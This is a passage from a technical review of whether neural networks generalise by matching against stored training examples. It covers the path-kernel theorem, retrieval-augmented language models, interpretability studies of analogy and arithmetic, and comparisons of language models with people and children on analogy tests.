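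One can get the same results by measuring similarity. Multiplying (1, 2) by (2, 1) entry by entry and adding gives 4, and 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2. Doing the same with (2, −1) gives a similarity of 0 and therefore no change. In a larger network, the similarity is between two lists of sensitivities, which show how much the output for each input would change if each weight changed slightly. Two inputs are similar if the same adjustments to the weights would raise or lower both outputs. Domingos adds up these similarities over the whole course of training and calls the result the path kernel:

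K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Here ∇y(x) is the list of sensitivities for x, and the integral adds up the products over training. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the trained network's output has the form of the sum above, whatever its architecture. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are effectively a superposition of its training examples, and that applying the network to a new input matches that input against all of them at once. This would explain why networks sometimes repeat training examples and their performance can drop quickly on unfamiliar inputs.

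### Coefficients that change with the input

Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients and b in this theorem depend on x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. If the coefficients could vary without restriction, the formula could describe any program, because one could set every similarity to 1 and give a single training example a coefficient equal to the correct output for x. The theorem's coefficients are not arbitrary, since each is an average, weighted by an example's similarity to x, of how strongly training pushed on that example's output. But it is hard to regard them as the stored importance of an example.

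Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence "difficult to interpret" and suggested stopping the proof one step earlier. The coefficients then depend on the stage of training but no longer on x. The change in the network at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, but the similarity measure keeps changing as the network learns. They also extended the theorem to training steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes.

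Others tried to get fixed coefficients. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) does so for cases where training always pushes a given example's output in the same direction. It includes the size of each push in the similarity measure, so each coefficient is either 1 or −1. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, replied that the resulting measure isn't symmetric. The similarity of x to a training example can differ from the similarity of the example to x, so the measure isn't a true kernel.

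Their own version is exact for networks of finite size and ordinary training steps. It follows the path the weights actually took and produces a separate kernel machine for each step. These combine into a single machine with fixed coefficients if the slope of the error measure stays constant during training, which they argue is true of the measure most classifiers use. The network must also give the same output for every input before training, so they set the weights in its last layer to zero.

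Bell and colleagues tested this on a small network that sorted points into three clusters, and the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to the limit of the computer's precision. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, a close match required dividing each training step into 200 parts.

The exact versions answer the objection about coefficients for the networks they cover. But they don't show that such networks match in the sense that matters for claim B, because the theorem also applies to a network that has learned a rule. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at zero. It trains on one example, with input 1 and correct output 2. Gradient descent brings the weight to 2, and the network then doubles any number correctly, including 1,000. According to the kernel formula, its answer for 1,000 comes from that number's similarity to 1. The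 formula measures similarity as the product of the two inputs, so 1,000 counts as a thousand times as similar to 1 as 1 is to itself.

Nobody would normally call that resemblance, and the network doesn't get worse as inputs become less like its training example. So the theorem alone doesn't support Domingos's explanation of why networks fail on unfamiliar inputs. The explanation also depends on what kind of similarity a particular network has learned. Experiments by Courtois and colleagues also suggest this. Their networks handled simple tasks perfectly, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed when the inputs were too different from the training set. Domingos's formula applies to both the successes and the failures.

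### Adding literal lookup to a language model

Engineers have also built systems that match new text against stored text by design, which makes them a useful comparison with ordinary language models. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) started with a transformer trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ran it over the same text again and saved an entry for every token, pairing the transformer's internal representation of the preceding text with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the combined system, kNN-LM, finds the 1,024 entries with the most similar representations, weights each by exp(−distance), and adds up the weights for each possible next word. It then mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction, giving the lookup a weight of about a quarter.

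The usual measure of success is perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words, so lower is better. Adding the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. It helped most with rare facts and names. In one example, a passage about the rugby player Joseph Warbrick ended with "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word was "development". The transformer gave "development" a probability of 0.124. The lookup found another sentence about Warbrick's lasting impact and gave "development" a probability of 0.998.

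In another experiment, a transformer trained on 100 million tokens and combined with a store of about 3 billion predicted text better than the same kind of transformer trained on all 3 billion without a store. Their perplexities were 13.73 and 15.17, where lower is better. This is encouraging for claim B. However, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) traces 55 percent of kNN-LM's improvement to combining two of the transformer's internal representations, which works without any retrieval.

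Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a more literal matcher. It compares actual strings of text, with no learned representation. Given a passage, the program finds the longest stretch at the end of it that also occurs somewhere in its data, and counts which tokens followed that stretch there. With 360 billion tokens of data, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases. An older method that looks back only four tokens managed 29 percent. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was above 75 percent. (They removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, so the program couldn't simply find the same document.)

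A lot of writing is therefore predictable from exact repetition. But the program works well only as a supplement, because it gives zero probability to any continuation it has never seen, and one such continuation in the test makes its perplexity infinite. Meta's largest Llama-2 language model, with 70 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 4.65, and adding exact matching over 1.8 trillion tokens reduced this to 3.95. The 13-billion-parameter version with matching scored 4.42, better than the largest model without it. In preliminary experiments, however, Liu and colleagues found that matching could do harm when the model wrote new text, since it sometimes proposed an irrelevant token and the text went off course.

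### Lookup and reasoning

Lower perplexity also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added kNN retrieval to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a store of general text, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 10.63 to 9.74, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also fell, from 14.83 to 12.05 percent. Most other losses on reasoning tests were smaller, often less than a point, and a few scores improved.

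One example shows how retrieval can lead to a wrong answer. The question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks how many instruments there are. The language model alone answers 11, which is correct. The retrieval step finds passages in which a number comes next, such as one about a schedule "with a total completion time of" 10, and the combined system answers 10. The retrieved passages match the question in that both call for a number, but the right number depends on a calculation that none of the stored passages contains.

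Geng and colleagues also tested their models with the correct answer always among the retrieved neighbours. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different places, accuracy rose from 25 to 50 percent. Better retrieval would therefore help, but the models still got half the questions wrong when the right answer was available. Their stores had at most 610 million tokens, and their models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

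Lookup can help with reasoning if it comes at a different point. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek added a module called Engram to a modern language model. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up an entry in a huge table. It then compares the entry with the model's representation of the text so far, using much the same arithmetic as attention, and reduces the entry's influence if the two don't fit.

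The underlying model is a mixture of experts, which contains many subnetworks but uses only a few for any one token. Cheng and colleagues kept the total size and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they split the spare parameters between subnetworks and the lookup table. The model did best when the table got 20 to 25 percent. It had to reconstruct common phrases by computation when the table was too small, and it lost the capacity for tasks that depend on context when the table was too large. They concluded that in the second case "memory cannot replace computation".

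They then compared two models with 27 billion parameters, one with the table and one without. The table raised the score on MMLU, a test made up largely of exam questions, from 57.4 to 60.4, and the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9. The lookup table helped more with reasoning than with knowledge, which may seem odd. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary transformer uses several early layers just to recognise a familiar phrase. In an example from earlier research, a model processing the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country in its first layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only at the sixth layer. A table can supply the phrase almost immediately, which leaves more layers for other work. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the other.

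This probably also explains why retrieval hurt reasoning in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. There, the neighbours contributed directly to the next-word prediction after the transformer had finished its computation. Engram's entries arrive early, so later layers can use or override them. When Cheng and colleagues tried a single lookup at different depths, it worked best at the second layer and less well deeper in the network. The results support a mixed version of claim B, in which networks benefit from retrieving stored patterns but need much other computation to use them.

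### A learned measure of similarity

Even when a system works by matching, the hard part may be deciding what counts as similar. "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should lead to nearly the same predictions, although they share only one word. Khandelwal and colleagues tested how much this matters in their model, kNN-LM, by replacing its learned representations with a simple count of matching word sequences. On their validation text, the learned representations reduced perplexity by 1.9 points and the word-sequence counts by only 0.2. Most of the benefit therefore depended on representations from a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters. kNN-LM does match contexts, but only as its last step, after the transformer has placed contexts with similar continuations close together.

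Khandelwal and colleagues drew a conclusion more favourable to claim B, suggesting that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than learning to predict the next word. If so, a network could do well by learning a good measure of similarity and retrieving the rest from memory. But the measure can include any amount of the reasoning. Suppose a program has stored "17 + 26 = 43" and "40 + 2 = 42", and has to work out 17 + 25. If it treats sums as similar when they share digits, it picks the first and answers 43. If it treats them as similar when they have the same total, it picks the second and answers 42. The second measure always leads to the right answer if a sum with that total is stored, but the program has to add 17 and 25 to find the match.

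Supporters of the kernel argument also hold opposite views on whether a network's main achievement is storing examples or learning how to represent them, even though their mathematics is nearly the same. Domingos holds that his theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new ways of representing data. In his account, they select from features that the architecture already provides. Bell and colleagues found that, in their exact kernel, a training example's influence was not proportional to its distance from the new input. They concluded that a network mostly learns to transform the space of inputs, after which only a trivial calculation remains.

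A defender of claim B can reply that the learned measure is itself made of matching, since each unit compares its input with a small template, as in Hinton's bird detector. On this view, a transformer's representation of "Dickens wrote" comes entirely from a great many simple matches. That is a fair description of much of the arithmetic, but it also applies to conventional computers. A unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 turns on only when both inputs are 1. This is the logical operation "and", and together with a similar unit for "not", it can be used to build the circuits of any digital computer, including one that runs symbolic AI. If matching includes everything that such units can do, claim B is true of neural networks but no longer distinguishes them from the machines Hinton contrasted them with.

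## What trained models do inside when they generalise

Even if every unit in a network does simple matching, training can combine the units into very different procedures for handling new cases. Researchers look for these procedures by recording the activity inside a trained network, or by altering that activity and seeing how the answer changes. The second method gives stronger evidence, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

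### Learning an analogy from scratch

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on an artificial world with two sets of entities that share one relational structure. Suppose one set contains a, b and c, and the other contains x, y and z. If a has relation 1 to b and relation 2 to c, then x has relation 1 to y and relation 2 to z. The training data contained three kinds of fact:

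- Single relations, such as "a, relation 1, b".
- Two relations in a row. If b has relation 3 to c, then "a, relation 1, relation 3" leads to c.
- Counterparts, such as "a, counterpart, x".

Minegishi and colleagues normally held back a tenth of the second and third kinds for testing. To complete "c, counterpart" without having seen that fact in training, a network has to use the fact that c and z have the same place in their respective sets. This is analogy in the strict sense, since the entities are arbitrary symbols with no features in common.

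The networks first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two relations (composition), and only later learned to find counterparts (analogy). Analogy was also more fragile than composition. It took much longer to learn with more entities, and it never appeared when there were only 100 relations, probably because the entities' roles were too hard to tell apart. Removing many of the single relations also prevented analogy but did little harm to composition.

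During training, the embeddings of the two sets moved into matching arrangements, so that the same vector led from each entity to its counterpart. The trained networks then found an entity's counterpart by adding this vector to the entity's embedding. This is the same calculation as in the "king" and "queen" example, but here the experimenters could watch the arrangement form.

Minegishi and colleagues tracked how close counterparts were by adding up the squared distances between them, a measure called Dirichlet energy. This total fell substantially before the networks became good at analogies. In one setting, a network learned to find counterparts and later lost the ability, and the counterparts moved apart again as it did. The timing fits the explanation well, but the researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

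Gemma 2, a family of Google language models already trained on ordinary text, showed similar signs. When the prompt contained a small puzzle of the same kind, the representations of counterparts moved closer together in the later layers as the correct answer became more probable. Llama models showed the same pattern, and so did the larger Gemma model on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language. But the smaller Gemma model depended more on notation than a general method for mapping relations should. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.74 when each entity had a marker such as "<e7>", and only 0.09 when each entity was a bare number.

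Larger networks were consistently better at composition, but not at analogy. Networks with embeddings of 64 numbers almost never learned to find counterparts. Those with 128 or 256 did best, and those with 512 had more difficulty. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but Minegishi and colleagues got strong results from them after adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They warn that the problem with depth may lie in the tuning. Their main comparisons of size used one fixed learning rate, so tuning may also explain part of the result for width. All these networks are tiny, so they are a poor guide to the limits of large models. But the results show that a larger network trained in the same way doesn't necessarily get better at every kind of generalisation.

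### Shared features and the order of learning

A network can also make looser analogies, inferring that two things with one property in common share another. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied this with facts like "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", testing whether a network would also classify a chair as furniture.

They proved that a simplified transformer can learn to do this if training gives the two objects nearly the same internal representation. Learning that both are used for resting makes their representations more similar. After that, any adjustment that makes the network answer "furniture" for a sofa has nearly the same effect on its answer for a chair. This is the process behind Domingos's kernel formula, in which training on one example changes the output for similar ones.

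The order of training therefore matters. If a network learns that a sofa is furniture before it learns that sofas and chairs are similar, its representations of the two stay separate and the new fact doesn't transfer to chairs. In a test with made-up facts, a network with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 succeeded every time when it learned the category last, but only 0.7 percent of the time when it learned the similarity last. On facts in ordinary language, Qwen-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded 75 percent of the time when it learned the category last and 34 percent when it learned the similarity last. The gap may be smaller because such a model has already learned something about chairs and sofas.

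This is matching by features, and it has the usual weakness that its conclusions can be false. One example in *Feature Resemblance* gives feathers to a pika, a small mammal, calls it a bird and then transfers "bird" to a finch. Xu and colleagues count a transfer as a success whether or not the conclusion is true, so the network's conclusions, like SME's inferences, still need checking.

Xu and colleagues also extend the theory to reasoning in two steps, where A leads to B and B leads to C. Their GPT-2 network couldn't get from A to C after learning the two steps separately. When the training data also included the apparently useless fact that B is B, it succeeded 99.7 percent of the time. The extra fact gave A and B similar representations, so what the network had learned about B transferred to A. They conclude that two-step reasoning is a form of analogy in their simplified setting. That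 would support claim B, but only for steps a network takes without writing them down. A language model that writes down B before continuing can use what it has learned about B directly.

### Where analogies in language models fail

Language models trained on ordinary text can fail at an analogy even when they can recall all the facts it needs. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". It included only questions where the model could name both authors but couldn't answer "George Orwell" without seeing the first pair.

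Researchers copied the model's activity at "Jane Austen" into a second prompt that asked for a description in words, to find out what that activity represented. The middle and upper layers contained facts about the people and books whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation "author of" was missing much more often when the model answered incorrectly.

In some failures, the model seemed to have the relation but didn't apply it. Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in each failed question with a pair from a question the model had answered correctly. This fixed 32 to 38 percent of the failures, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the activity at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as". This fixed 26 to 38 percent of the remaining failures, although they reported results only for the combination of layers that worked best. By contrast, earlier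 research suggests that people mostly struggle to find the relation, and apply it fairly easily once they have it.

Lee and colleagues also tested analogies between short stories. The model had to choose between a story with the same structure as the original and a distractor that shared many of the original's nouns. A simple classifier could tell the two apart 83 percent of the time from activity in layers 20 to 30 of one model, against 50 percent for guessing. They then counted pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match inside the model. In one case, "house" paired with "lungs" and "water" with "air". The original had more such pairs with the analogous story than with the distractor when the model answered correctly, and usually fewer when it answered wrongly. This looks like Gentner's one-to-one pairing, but the measure doesn't check whether the relations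 between the paired words correspond.

People can easily overestimate what a classifier finds. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers of this kind, called probes, with the answers models gave when asked directly. One task was to find stories that illustrated the same proverb as a given story. A score of 1 meant that every matching story ranked above every other story. A probe on a small Llama model scored about 0.35, and so did the model's own answers. The much stronger GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked directly.

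The small model seemed to have knowledge that its answers didn't show in the task based on Augustine's Latin sermons. The task was to find phrases with parallel wording, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The probe scored 0.93 and the model's answers only 0.18. But parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only distance scored 0.98. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, so they didn't contain this clue. The probe may therefore have picked up the phrases' positions, in which case its high score isn't evidence of hidden knowledge about rhetoric.

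### Invented adjectives

The experiments so far have concerned analogies, but claim B also covers ordinary generalisation. English grammar provides a direct test of whether models generalise from exemplars or from rules. "Available" becomes "availability" and "selfish" becomes "selfishness", but adjectives ending in -ive or -ous can take either -ity or -ness.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". They tested which noun GPT-J, an open language model, assigned a higher probability. They then compared the results with the choices of two psychological models trained on GPT-J's own training text, one that extracts rules and Nosofsky's exemplar model. Each psychological model had one version that counted each distinct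 word once and another that counted every occurrence.

The rule model and the exemplar model can make different predictions, as they do for "pepulative". Words ending in -tive usually take -ity, so the rule model predicts "pepulativity". The exemplar model gives more weight to close neighbours, such as "manipulative". "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the version of the exemplar model that counts every occurrence predicts "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

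For regular endings like -able and -ish, the rule and exemplar models matched GPT-J's choices equally often. For -ous, the exemplar model that counted occurrences matched 70 percent of GPT-J's choices, and the better rule model matched 66 percent. For -ive the figures were 69 and 66, which is not a statistically reliable difference. Hofmann and colleagues say their findings refute the idea that GPT-J uses rules here, but a lead of a few points over one rule model can't establish that, especially when the exemplar model fails to match about three in ten of GPT-J's choices.

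Their second argument was that, for adjectives with only one attested noun, GPT-J preferred that noun more strongly if it was common in the training text, even for the most regular endings. If a rule produced "selfishness" from scratch each time, the word's frequency shouldn't matter. But training rewards a language model for giving common words a high probability, so a network that had learned both the rule and the word would show the same effect. Better evidence for the exemplar account is that frequency mattered more for endings where -ity and -ness compete, as the account predicts.

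Twenty-two English speakers also chose nouns for the invented adjectives. The exemplar model fitted their choices best too, but in the version that counts each word once. GPT-4 agreed with the majority choice on only 44 percent of the -ive words and 40 percent of the -ous words, and GPT-J did somewhat better. The results support claim A for this small part of language, but they only partially support claim B, because the language models seem to match new words against stored ones differently from people.

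### Sums from rules of thumb

Arithmetic has exact rules, whereas word endings are too irregular for an exact rule to cover them all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for exact rules in four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3. The models had to complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without first writing out any working.

To find the parts that mattered, they ran the model on this prompt and on another, such as "21 + 17 =". They then replaced one part's activity in the first run with its activity in the second and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or roughly 1.5 percent of each layer's units, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

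Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of these units as simple heuristics, or rules of thumb. One responded to subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Some others responded when the first number was even. No single heuristic gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, suppose one unit makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another even answers, a third answers ending in 3 or 8, and a fourth answers below 165. Only the correct answer, 158, fits all four.

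Switching off all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. When the model made mistakes with all its units on, it usually had enough relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

Nikankin and colleagues place this way of adding between memorising sums and following an algorithm. Each unit matches the input to a pattern, as Hinton's edge detector does. The pattern covers sums the model has never seen, so the unit also works like a very narrow rule. But the units together lack the main advantage of written addition, which works for numbers of any length. The models had little chance to use that method because they process a number like 226 as one token, not as separate digits. A model that processes one digit at a time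 might work differently.

### Heads that track roles

The strongest evidence for something more abstract comes from a simple word task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 sequences of random words in the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat tree cat" and "lamp river lamp", for example, the model should complete "stone cloud" with "stone". It got 95 percent right, and because the words were random, knowing which ones usually go together doesn't help. Psychologists have used patterns like this to argue that infants can learn abstract rules.

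Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, find which earlier word in an example is the same as its last word. They pass on that word's position, which shows whether the last word has role A or role B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished sequence and make it the answer.

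To test this, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word has different roles. "Cat" ends both "cat tree cat" and "tree cat cat", but it is A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the output of certain heads from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other rule. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them to get that effect.

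The heads that predict roles are largely separate from the ordinary induction heads, which copy what followed a word the last time it appeared. Heads' scores on the test for predicting roles were only weakly correlated with their scores on the test for copying (0.13).

This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind needs, since the model can put any word into a role and take it out again. But the roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason, as it does for people in Wason's selection task.

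### Two solutions to the same task

Resemblance and roles could be competing explanations of how networks generalise, or they could describe parts of one process. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and found that the same kind of network can learn either a statistical solution or one based on roles.

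The test for roles was to replace the average pattern of activity for A with the one for B, or the reverse, at the last word of the example. The flip rate is how often this makes the network give the other rule's answer. A high rate means the network's answer depends on a representation of the role that works for different words.

The flip rate depended mostly on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it was zero when the network first became accurate, and with 500 or more it was close to 100 percent. At 100 words it was 5 percent for networks that had learned two rules and 95 percent for networks that had learned ten. Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. These networks were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but their flip rate was close to zero. When the test reversed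 the words' roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed. They had learned which words usually go in which place, which was enough to get the earlier sequences right without knowing the rule.

Networks with 50 or 100 words first solved the task without roles, then developed roles after much more training. The design of the network mattered little. Even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, although how it represents roles is unknown. These small networks reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads in Llama 3, and they applied the rule to new words differently.

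The two solutions give different answers once familiar words change places, so they can be rival explanations of how a particular network does a particular task. But neither has to explain everything a network does, since the large version of Llama 3 has both the arithmetic heuristics and the heads that track roles.

The role-tracking process has layers of matching and abstraction. A symbol abstraction head compares words to find two that are the same, and a retrieval head compares roles to find the right word. Both heads do matching, but the head between them works with roles that almost any word can fill. The process therefore gives the right answer for words that have never appeared together, as a rule would. This supports claim B if claim B means that networks build their procedures out of matching. It counts against the stronger version, that a network can handle a new case only to the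 extent that the case resembles its training examples.

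## How language models compare with people on analogy tests

If a language model solves analogies by relying on their resemblance to its training text, it should do worse when the surface of a familiar puzzle changes but the abstract problem stays the same. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by giving the same puzzles to models and people. The scores have gone out of date quickly, but the arguments about how to interpret them are still relevant.

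### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on four kinds of analogy:

- Digit matrices: the rows of a grid might read "2 3 4", "3 4 5" and "4 5 ?", where the missing number is 6. The format imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses pictures.
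- Letter strings, like the puzzles for Copycat.
- Word analogies, such as "hot is to cold as tall is to what?"
- Stories, where the task is to choose which of two stories is more analogous to a third.

GPT-3 had no special training for these tasks. On the matrices, it beat the average of 40 students on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. On letter strings, its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the odds for a group of 57 students. It matched or beat people on three of four sets of word analogies and scored slightly lower on the fourth. The students were clearly better at the stories. When the stories came from different domains, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing.

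The matrices are the best evidence that GPT-3 wasn't repeating answers from its training text, because Webb and colleagues invented them for this experiment. But GPT-3 received the digits as separate symbols, whereas someone taking Raven's test has to pick out the shapes and their features from a picture. This is similar to the old complaint that people had done the hardest part of SME's work by writing its descriptions.

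Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the tumour problem. Without a story, its solution was to inject a source of radiation into the tumour. After the story about the general, its solution was to aim several weak rays so that they met at the tumour. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the general's, it returned to the injection until the researchers prompted it to consider the earlier stories. Gick and Holyoak's participants had also needed a hint. However, the GPT-3 tests were single exchanges, and the model could use the story only while it was in the prompt.

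GPT-3 did badly on Holyoak's task with the genie and the two bowls. It could identify which parts of the story corresponded to which parts of the problem, but most of its solutions made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed the failures to its poor grasp of physical objects rather than to its ability to map relations. They later used the same kind of argument to defend language models against critics.

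### Scrambled alphabets and moved blanks

Hodel and West (2023) made the first challenge in *Response*, arguing that the original methods couldn't show that GPT-3 was really reasoning about new problems. When they shuffled the alphabet and used larger gaps between letters, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the puzzles more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. Suppose "b" and "u" swap places. If "cde" changes to "cdf", then "rst" should change to "rsb", because "b" now follows "t". The puzzle is as easy as before for anyone who understands "replace the last letter with the next one", but "rsb" is a much less familiar string than "rsu".

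On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the alphabet became stranger. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75 percent and GPT-4 averaged 45 percent. The gap was much smaller on the hardest problems, where people scored 26 percent and GPT-4 scored 20 percent.

On the digit matrices, replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or to people, and GPT-4 still scored higher, 79 percent to 70. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the last cell to a random one, GPT-4's score fell from 81 percent to 48, while people scored 77. GPT-4 could identify the blank's position in a simple grid, so it hadn't misread the format. Its score may have fallen because language models are trained to continue text, and filling in the last cell does that but filling in a middle cell doesn't.

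GPT-4's score on the stories also depended on the order of the answer choices. It chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 percent either way. Paraphrasing the right story, so that its sentences no longer ran parallel to the original's, lowered GPT-4's score from 86 to 72 percent and people's from 78 to 70. Eighteen stories are too few to show that paraphrasing hurt GPT-4 more than it hurt people.

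### Children and a list of symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, used simpler puzzles and added children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved five puzzles in the ordinary Latin alphabet, then matching ones in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. Part of the list ran "@ % ! ^", so if "ab" changes to "ac" in the Latin alphabet, "@ %" changes to "@ !" in the list. These are the percentages of correct answers:

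| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models beat or roughly matched the children on the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children on the symbols. The children's scores were far from perfect, but they didn't fall on the symbols. The models' results are close to what one would expect from a system that depends on resemblance to familiar text.

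Stevenson and colleagues tested whether the models did worse simply because they couldn't follow the order of a new list. Claude 3.5 was good at naming the symbols before and after a given one, yet its score on the analogies still dropped. The models also sometimes copied a change literally, which the children and adults never did. For example, when "ab" changed to "ac" and the new string was "gh", a model might answer "gc" instead of "gi".

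### Counting or analogy

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that to solve such a puzzle, a model has to work out each letter's position in the new order, and language models were known to count badly. They therefore gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code.

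In one puzzle, the scrambled alphabet began "x y l k w b f z t", and "qahv" changed to "qahm". GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved two places along, and applied the same change to "kwbf". The letter two places after "f" was "t", so it correctly answered "kwbt". GPT-4 did about as well as people on these problems with code, and significantly worse without it. A second scrambled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised the published puzzles.

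Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the puzzles require counting. A solver can find the letter after "t" by looking along the list, without knowing that "t" is ninth. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 directly, it always named the next item correctly and nearly always named the previous one, with both symbols and rearranged letters. Poor counting is therefore a weak explanation for its failures on puzzles that move a letter by one place, though a better one for its failures on puzzles with larger gaps.

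The comparison in Webb and colleagues also changed two things at once. GPT-4 with code could write out its reasoning, while the version without code was told to give only the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. Stevenson and colleagues similarly limited each answer to ten tokens, whereas people could think before they typed. The reply by Webb and colleagues doesn't show that counting was the whole problem, but it does show that GPT-4 could find an unfamiliar relation and apply it with suitable help, which is hard to explain if it only recognised old puzzles.

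### From words to symbols

Letter strings have little meaning, so Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, designed puzzles that connect words to symbols. In one, "square" goes with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C". The answer for "oval" is "c c", since an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. They tested 194 people, mostly students, and several models. On the basic version, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not differ reliably from people.

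Small changes to the test affected models and people differently. Listing the same pairs in a different order lowered the scores of all three models but not of people. In another version, random words replaced the related ones, so the best strategy was to ignore the words and continue the pattern of symbols. People mostly did this, but the models did much worse, even though GPT-4 and Claude 3 continued the same patterns well when there were no words. When only the last word was unrelated to the others, however, people scored about 50 percentage points lower than in the version without words.

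A second experiment required knowing what the words meant. Each animal came with a row of symbols. The number of symbols matched the animal's number of legs, and their type showed whether it was a mammal. Measuring how similar the animals are overall doesn't solve the puzzle, because a dog and a horse get the same symbols while a dog and a human don't. Claude 3's results were statistically indistinguishable from people's in all four versions of this experiment. GPT-4 beat people by about 70 percent to 40 when the puzzle used two properties without numbers, but scored only 20 to 30 percent when it had to produce the right number of symbols, which does look like a problem with counting.

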